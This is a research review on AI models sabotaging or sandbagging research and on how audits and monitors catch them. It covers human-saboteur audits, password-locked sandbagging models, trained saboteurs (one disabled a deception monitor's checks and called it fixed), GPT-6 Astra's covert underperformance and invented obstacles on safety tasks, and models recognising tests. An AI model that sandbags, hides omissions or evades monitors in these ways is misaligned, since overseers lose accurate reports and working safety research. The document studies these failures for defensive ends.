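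The correlation also shows only how auditors improve against a fixed opponent, because one person produced all the sabotage. The study doesn't measure how much a saboteur would gain from extra ability, and in the games that Engels and colleagues studied, the outcome depended on whether deceivers or guards gained more.

### Combining several audits

Different auditors often found different flaws. To measure how much combining audits could help, Shenoy and colleagues gave each flaw the best grade it received from any audit in a group.

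| Auditor | One audit | Two audits | All 3 to 6 human audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 21.9% | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.1% | 45.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32.6% | 42.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.8% | 40.9% | – |

If misses were independent and every flaw were equally hard to find, two people would score about 39% and two Fable 5.1 audits about 60%. Both pairs scored lower, with a much larger shortfall for Fable 5.1. That is what one would expect if a model misses the same flaws each time it audits a project. But some flaws were harder to find than others, which also reduces the benefit of a second audit. Shenoy and colleagues caution that their data don't establish whether AI auditors overlap more than people do.

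Pairing two different auditors didn't always beat using the same one twice, because the second auditor also has to be reasonably good. For major flaws, a person and Fable 5.1 together scored 52.0%, slightly below the 55.9% from two Fable 5.1 audits. Sol and Fable 5.1 together scored 56.6%.

Three 30-minute human audits combined scored higher on major flaws (39.0%) than a single 90-minute audit (25.2%). The comparison slightly favors the short audits, because three people submitted 15 guesses in total while one person submitted five. The researchers also didn't plan it as an experiment. Still, the result fits with the fine-tuning project, where auditors found one flaw quickly and then spent an hour without finding the other major ones.

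Auditors would reach these combined scores only if somebody could pick out their correct guesses. The researchers did this with the list of planted flaws, which a developer wouldn't have. A developer with six reports would have 30 guesses, and the auditors' stated confidence would barely help it choose among them. The developer could test each proposed fix by rerunning part of the project, but the number of reruns would grow with every extra auditor.

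All the human and AI reports combined left 13 of the 33 flaws not fully identified. Five of those 13 were major flaws that no auditor even partly identified, though two of the five came from a pair of nearly identical records. More auditors of the same kinds would probably not have found those five major flaws.

### When the saboteur chooses where to attack

The saboteur could partly predict which sabotage would escape notice. After finishing a sabotaged project, it rated how easy the sabotage would be to catch, from 0 to 4. These ratings correlated with the performance of both human auditors (0.53) and AI auditors (0.59).

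Shenoy and colleagues then asked how the auditors would have scored if the saboteur had kept only the attacks rated hardest to catch. Across all ten rated attacks, identification scores were 24.7% for people and 27.0% on average for the AIs. These scores gave major flaws three times the weight of minor ones. On the two attacks rated hardest to catch, both scores were zero, because no human or AI auditor had named any flaw, even partly.

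The selection argument applies to the choice of project as well as the choice of flaw. Auditors' average performance on projects that a saboteur had to attack will overstate how well they do against a saboteur that can wait for a project where it is less likely to be caught.

The AUROC for general suspicion didn't fall in the same way. For humans, it was 0.75 on the two hardest attacks and 0.59 on all attacks, while the AI average was 0.64 on the two hardest and 0.62 on all. Auditors could correctly suspect a project and still misidentify the flaw. Such suspicion is somewhat useful, because a developer can have a different author repeat the project without knowing where the flaw is. But auditors also suspected many honest projects, so much of the repeated work would be unnecessary.

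A zero from only two attacks is very little evidence that such flaws are impossible to find. The researcher also rated the attacks after completing them. A saboteur that had to decide at the start of a project would know less and might leave traces of an abandoned attempt.

Some AI models could make these forecasts about as well as the saboteur. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were each given the sabotaged records and a list of the planted flaws, and predicted how well human auditors would do. Sonnet 5's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual scores, while Opus 4.8's had a correlation of 0.07. A deceptive model might be able to judge its chances of being caught, but general ability doesn't guarantee it. Developers could use the same kind of forecast to decide which projects need a closer look.

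### Research results are hard to predict

A saboteur that wants to change a conclusion has to know what the honest conclusion would be. To make a useful method look useless, for example, it first has to know that the method is useful. Otherwise it may take the risk of sabotaging an experiment that would have failed anyway.

Shenoy and colleagues gave their saboteur the honest result in advance, but they measured how hard it would have been to guess. Before six of the honest projects began, three or four researchers predicted the answers to each project's main questions. When their answers were weighted by importance, 39.8% were right, 27.6% were partly right and 32.6% were wrong. Ten AI models did about as well, with 34% to 47% of their answers fully right.

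The saboteur's plans changed considerably after it saw the honest project's results. Of the ten sabotaged records with planning notes, five used its most promising idea from before the honest project and the other five dropped it. Seven of the ten contained major flaws that the saboteur thought of only after the honest project. A saboteur without those results would probably do worse, though the study didn't measure by how much.

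The saboteur in the fine-tuning project also wrongly predicted that the late test would show nothing, and this mistake exposed the learning rate. The project was among the hardest to predict, with people getting only 26.6% of the answers fully right, and Shenoy and colleagues suspect that this difficulty is related to the saboteur's mistake.

An earlier paper, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), also found that experts struggle to predict results. Researchers saw two ideas from published papers and judged which had performed better. The majority of five experts picked the right one in 22 of 45 cases, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 past results was right in 29 of the 45, and in 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Leading models without that training did no better than guessing.

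Newer models can predict some results without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a working machine-learning program, its current score and a proposed change, and asked for the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would go up or down for 82% of 269 changes. It was less accurate about the size of the change. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes, and it tended to underestimate large changes.

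Models had proposed the changes after receiving instructions to raise the score in half of the cases and lower it in the other half. Many of the changes had the opposite effect. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that tries to shift a result may shift it the wrong way. Predicting a score after one change to a program is probably easier than predicting what a new research project will conclude, so the 82% doesn't mean that a model would usually know the honest result in advance.

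This constraint on saboteurs is likely to weaken. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well models from GPT-4 Turbo onwards could predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, given the scores of earlier experiments in the same project. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 on the paper's scale. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives a slightly different score each time. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and if the trend continues they will have closed 90% of it by around October 2030. That date is a long extrapolation from a slow improvement, with the error falling by about 0.05 a year.

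Access to past results may help AI auditors sooner. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), models ranked untested changes more accurately when they had records of earlier experiments in the same setting, and adding the records could improve accuracy more than switching to another model. A model that does much of a company's research would have plenty of such records, and an AI auditor could have access to them too.

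Unpredictable results also make the auditor's job harder. If experts get only 40% of the answers fully right, honest projects will often produce surprises, so a surprising conclusion is not a reliable warning sign. The best predictors were also not reliably the best auditors. Among nine models, prediction accuracy had a correlation of −0.04 with AUROC on the same six projects, though its correlation with success at naming major flaws was 0.44.

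An author can sabotage a project without predicting anything, by doing poor work, as GPT-6 Astra appears to have done on some of OpenAI's safety research tasks.

For sabotage that does depend on knowing the result, Shenoy and colleagues suggest rerunning important experiments under slightly different conditions. A saboteur would have to keep its false result plausible in every version, and could predict wrongly in any of them. They also suggest having a weaker model repeat a project without seeing the original results, so that an auditor has an independent set to compare them with. They tested neither idea, and both would add to the cost of the research.

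## What have sabotage evaluations and audits of actual models found?

Shenoy and colleagues studied a human saboteur, but in a sabotage evaluation a model does the damage, usually because researchers have told it to. The evaluation measures how much harm the model does and how often a reviewer notices, but not whether the model would attempt sabotage without instructions.

Benton and colleagues ran an early set of these evaluations at Anthropic in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations*, they gave the attacking model several advantages in one of the evaluations, so they didn't treat its results as a strong sign of current danger. A model that succeeds with help may still fail in ordinary work. Failure is more informative, because a model that can't get sabotage past a reviewer even with help is unlikely to manage it alone.

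But a model may also fail at sabotage because the researchers didn't find the instructions that bring out its full ability, or because it held back during the evaluation. It might hold back to seem bad at sabotage, so that people would trust it with important work.

### Work with nothing wrong in it

Sandbagging is holding back on purpose. Anthropic describes a sandbagging model as one that performs at full ability on harmless tasks but shows more or less ability on dangerous ones depending on the situation. Benton and colleagues were less interested in cases where a model does badly because of its safety training or because the user asked an unclear question.

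Sandbagging is hard for a critic to catch because the work may contain no error. Suppose a model builds a classifier that is right 80% of the time when it could have built one that is right 90% of the time. The code may be correct, and the report may state the 80% accurately. To detect the sandbagging, a critic would need an estimate of how well the model could have done, which may not exist yet for a new model.

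In 2025, Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* reported a test on 16 machine-learning tasks, such as training a program to tell positive book reviews from negative ones. A model was secretly instructed to do badly without arousing suspicion. Another model then read the transcript and rated how suspicious it was from 1 to 10, without seeing how well the finished program scored. The main monitor was Claude 3 Sonnet, an older and weaker model of the kind a developer might already trust.

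Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not sandbag effectively with instructions alone, because the monitor's suspicion rose as the model's performance fell. It sandbagged much better when the researchers also showed it a successful example and let it plan in passages they deleted before the monitor read the transcript. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, didn't need the example. When it had one, it lowered its performance to about the normal level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without looking any more suspicious, which hid its improvement over the older model from the monitor.

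The researchers also measured how well monitors could separate sandbagged work from ordinary work. They focused on false-positive rates of around 5%, to avoid overwhelming the people who would follow up the alarms. At that rate, the monitors caught too few cases to be an effective defense. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet monitored its own sandbagged work, it did only slightly better than the older Claude 3 Sonnet.

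These monitors had only simple instructions, and all the models are now old. Anthropic also expected people to notice this sandbagging, some of which was quite obvious in the code.

The monitors did better at comparing several attempts at the same task. When a monitor picked the best of five attempts from a mix of honest and sandbagged ones, it chose an honest one about 1.5 to 3 times as often as random choice would have. Training that rewarded the chosen attempts might gradually discourage sandbagging, but Anthropic estimated this effect without doing the training. Of Anthropic's existing reward models, the one used to train Claude 3 Sonnet favored honest attempts, but the one used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not.

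### An audit with two sandbagging models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams of three or four people. The first team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests. The second team, the auditors, had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests. Most of the researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

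Each sandbagging model had a password that restored its abilities. The auditors didn't know the password, but the researchers used it to prove that the model could do better. With the password, the model's score had to rise by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test.

The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, tic-tac-toe and computer-security puzzles. A model called Cedar underperformed on many of them, while Oak underperformed only on the security puzzles. The other three models performed as well as they could. However, the first team had given some of the models harmless quirks that might look suspicious, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

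In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' work, change the instructions, examine the models' internal activity and compare each model with a small one they knew to be honest. They then had another 80 person-hours, when they could also train the models. The table shows the overall probability they gave that each model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if this was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one.

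| Model | What it was doing | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Working normally | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Working normally | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Working normally | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the auditors were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities because the rules rewarded confident answers. But the ranking would still have been wrong if they had been less confident.

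Even the correct verdict on Oak in the first phase was partly luck. The auditors noticed that something was wrong with the model but weren't clear about what it was. They were more confident that it was sandbagging on the reasoning test (92%), where it wasn't, than on the security puzzles (75%), where it was.

### What exposed the sandbagging

The auditors had done fairly well by reading the models' work in a trial game with simpler models. They caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms about the three honest ones. In the main game, they found nothing suspicious in Cedar's work because its wrong answers looked like a weaker model's honest mistakes.

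They also found many things suspicious in models that weren't hiding anything. An AI agent that read Baobab's answers to science questions flagged nonsensical arithmetic. It also flagged the score of 49.9% as so close to half that Baobab might have been aiming for 50%.

Yew is perhaps the most instructive false alarm. It was a copy of the small, honest model that the auditors used for comparison, with extra layers that made it look bigger but did nothing. The auditors expected a bigger model to be more capable, and when Yew wasn't, they concluded that it was sandbagging. To judge whether a model is holding back, a critic has to estimate the model's ability, and here the auditors' estimate was too high.

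The auditors also gave the models different instructions, hoping that a sandbagging model would suddenly improve. Honest models improved too, sometimes after irrelevant instructions such as Bible verses. Cedar improved less than Yew. Most of the auditors' wrong predictions in the first phase came from this method.

Probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity, did better. The auditors trained theirs on the difference between a model playing an honest character and the same model playing a dishonest one. Cedar scored high for deception on many tests, more consistently than any other model. But the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Double negatives, a quirk that Baobab and Oak shared, also triggered the probes, and the auditors had no good way to correct for that. Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password.

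The auditors finally exposed Cedar by training it repeatedly on a single example of a Claude model solving a problem from a test, then giving it the test again. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and they rose most where it had been holding back most. When the researchers did the same with Oak after the game, its score on the security puzzles rose by about 35 percentage points. The auditors would probably have caught Oak this way, but they had run out of time to train any model on those puzzles.

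A rise after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Oak's password raised its score on the security puzzles by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point rise after training must have had another cause. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions from one example, and the auditors continued to suspect it. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the example, whether or not it had been sandbagging.

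Ten models, counting the trial game, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. The first team also trained its models directly to underperform, so there was no reasoning about sandbagging for an auditor to read. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that decides for itself to sandbag might be easier to catch, because auditors could read its reasoning, or harder, if it adapts to their methods.

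### Restoring performance without proving anything

A developer that wants to know how dangerous a model is may not care whether it was sandbagging. It can train the model on a correct example, repeat the test and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, because training on one example of the right task raised every sandbagging model's performance to at least the level its password unlocked. The false alarms matter much less with this approach, because an honest model that improves after training has just been tested more generously.

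In this study, however, the example came from a Claude model that was more capable than the models under test. A developer whose new model is its most capable can't get examples that way. People can write some, but in research they may not know what the model's best work would look like.

Training on examples from a different task is less reliable, though such examples are easier to find. Training Cedar on one test usually improved its performance on the others too, because it was sandbagging broadly. The method didn't work against sandbagging confined to one kind of task. Training Cedar and Oak not to refuse requests didn't improve the performance of either model.

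*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* is about this harder problem. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.) The sandbagging model, gpt-oss-20b, has instructions to do badly only on Olympiad mathematics problems. Its training examples come from a separate trusted model, gpt-4.1-nano, and cover only problems on which gpt-oss-20b isn't sandbagging. For this to work, gpt-oss-20b has to learn to make an effort in general, including on the Olympiad problems. Copying the trusted model wouldn't be enough, since that could teach it the trusted model's weaknesses.

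Anthropic's 2025 study also tested whether a weaker model could repair sandbagged work, by having Claude 3 Sonnet revise what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced. The results were better than when Claude 3 Sonnet revised its own work, but they fell short of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's normal level and were often worse than the sandbagged originals. Apparently, a weaker model can make use of a stronger model's work but can't supply what the stronger model left out.

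### An audit of saboteurs that didn't hide

Anthropic audits new Claude models before releasing them and cites these audits as evidence that the models are unlikely to sabotage the company. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an audit would catch a saboteur by mixing three models trained to be saboteurs with two benign ones. All five were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems.

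The researchers trained the three saboteurs on transcripts of a model following instructions to sabotage Anthropic. The instructions were to do as much damage as possible in one saboteur's transcripts and to be subtle in the transcripts for the other two. The two saboteurs trained on subtle sabotage still sometimes took destructive actions that no honest mistake could explain. The researchers didn't train any of the three to hide its behavior from an audit.

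An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the five models, starting from about 700 instructions. Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

Individual conversations exposed the saboteurs. In one, the model had to fix a program that kept crashing and was meant to monitor other models for signs of deception. The model stopped the crashes by disabling the checks, then reported the program as fixed. In another, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

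The agent working alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the model trained to do maximum damage. It produced an overall report and average scores for each model, and the two subtler saboteurs did not stand out in either. The agent had nearly always flagged their sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this information when it summarized them, because many conversations, including those with the benign models, contained milder misbehavior of other kinds.

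Averages are particularly bad at showing rare misbehavior. Suppose 10 conversations out of 2,000 score 9 for misbehavior and the rest score 2. The 10 bad ones raise the average by less than 0.04, but a person who sorts the conversations by score will see them first. Bowman found most of his evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

The benign models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic releases, which made the audit harder than normal. One of them gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the saboteurs had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three would have stood out by their scores and the agent would have succeeded alone.

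In another way, the audit was easier than it should have been, because the saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more opportunities to catch them. But the agent still produced examples of blatant sabotage from two models that rarely committed it, doing so in less than 1% of cases on a separate set of ordinary users' coding tasks.

An audit must at least catch these saboteurs to be useful, but the result does not show how well it would do against a model that hides. Treutlein and colleagues suggest three harder tests: models that sabotage only through slightly poor choices, models trained to hide their aims, and models that recognise an audit and behave well until it is over. Taylor and colleagues had already shown that the first kind can be much harder to catch, since no single action by Cedar revealed its sabotage.

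### When nobody asks for sabotage

All the models described so far underperformed because somebody had trained or told them to. To find out whether a model would do so on its own, researchers can give it ordinary work that includes an opportunity for sabotage.

UK AISI built an evaluation to test whether models sabotage AI safety research. It simulates a model working inside an AI company, with tasks that include changing how hypothetical future AI systems behave and how independently they can act. With Anthropic, UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no spontaneous sabotage of safety research in the models tested.

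This is good evidence against frequent, recognisable sabotage, but weaker evidence against rare sabotage. If a model sabotages 1 task in 400, a tester needs to run about 1,200 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester also has to recognise it, which is difficult if the model merely does less than it could.

OpenAI discovered a case of that kind because staff complained that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary preliminary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, dates the discovery to August 20, 2026. One researcher's project on evaluating sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

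In November, OpenAI published its findings on what it called "covert underperformance" by GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes them at length. In most of the sessions that staff had complained about, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's automatic monitors didn't flag the behavior as misalignment.

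To test the complaint, OpenAI made pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. The two versions differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like research into making models more capable. OpenAI then scored Astra's work against a list of requirements hidden from the model. Astra met about 10% of the requirements when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capabilities research. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

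A critic reading one of these safety projects would have had trouble finding anything wrong, because Astra met few of the requirements in either version. A score of 10% on a hard task looks normal unless the critic knows that the same model scores 16% when the same problem is described differently.

OpenAI then removed some of the runs to see what lay behind the gap. IT之家 gives the results.

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
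|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| No open refusals | 5 points |
| Also no stated decision to withhold help secretly | 4.7 points |
| Also no sign of ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 points |

Nearly four fifths of the gap remained after OpenAI removed every run in which Astra openly refused or wrote that it would withhold help. A monitor that looked for a stated decision would therefore have missed most of the problem. Brief ethical doubts were a much better warning sign, but they may not have caused the poor work, since runs with doubts could also differ from other runs in ways the comparison doesn't control for.

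OpenAI also searched its employees' everyday requests to Astra.

| Astra's response | Safety and alignment requests | Capabilities requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decided in its reasoning to withhold help without saying so | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| Expressed ethical doubt in its reasoning | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| Refused openly | 1.63% | 0.56% |

The 0.25% is a minimum, because it counts only cases in which Astra wrote down its decision. In one case, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. It left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary.

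### Was it sabotage?

Astra misled the people it was working for, and in some cases it had written down its decision not to tell them. Its motive is less clear. OpenAI analysed Astra's reasoning on a large scale and found no evidence that it was trying to hide its abilities, influence decisions about its own deployment or strategically obstruct safety research. OpenAI's simplest hypothesis is that Astra was too cautious, but OpenAI can't rule out motives that Astra didn't write down.

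Much safety research involves things a model has learned to avoid, such as breaking into systems or training another model to evade a monitor. Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggested that Astra finds these tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse outright. When OpenAI told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half, as expected if caution were the cause. The everyday figures also fit this explanation fairly well, since open refusals rose along with secrecy. Astra openly refused about three times as often on safety requests as on capabilities requests.

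Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that an aligned model would say it didn't want to help. This objection holds even if the motive was harmless. Researchers can work around an open refusal, but if a model quietly does less, they may conclude that a promising method doesn't work.

Ward's definition of intent distinguishes the two explanations. If Astra was trying to hold back safety research, it would have had no reason to withhold help from a project that was certain to fail anyway. If it was only avoiding tasks that seemed wrong, it would have withheld help whether or not the project could succeed. OpenAI's paired tasks don't test this, because they vary the work's apparent purpose but not what would happen without Astra's help.

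The gap was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points as training went on. In certain tests, one of the graders used in that training scored secretly withholding help higher than either refusing or doing the whole task, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader caused the gap.

OpenAI also suspected a set of supervised fine-tuning examples. Training on them made models more likely to invent restrictions on what they were allowed to do. When the researchers subtracted the changes associated with those examples from the finished model, its safety work improved and the gap disappeared. Further experiments didn't show that the examples alone could account for the behavior, and developers don't normally subtract part of a model's training this way. The result is some evidence that developers can remove underperformance once they have found it, but OpenAI already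 knew which behavior it was looking for and had a test that measured it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being evaluated may behave differently than it does in real use. The news publication Transformer reports that, in its reasoning, Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an independent company that tested Astra before its release, concluded that this made its tests considerably less informative.

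This also limits what we can conclude from a favorable result. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in alignment evaluations. That may well be true of its everyday behavior too. But Astra was worse than Sol at safety research, and the first to notice were people trying to use it for that work.

The paired tasks may be less vulnerable to this problem than other tests. A model that recognised them as a test and tried to look good would presumably have worked equally hard on both versions, which would have hidden the gap. The 6-point gap could therefore be an underestimate, though a model might also become more cautious when it recognises a test of how it handles risky requests.

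thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November account of the two models that succeeded GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. A critic that sees only such a report may not know to ask about the obstacle.
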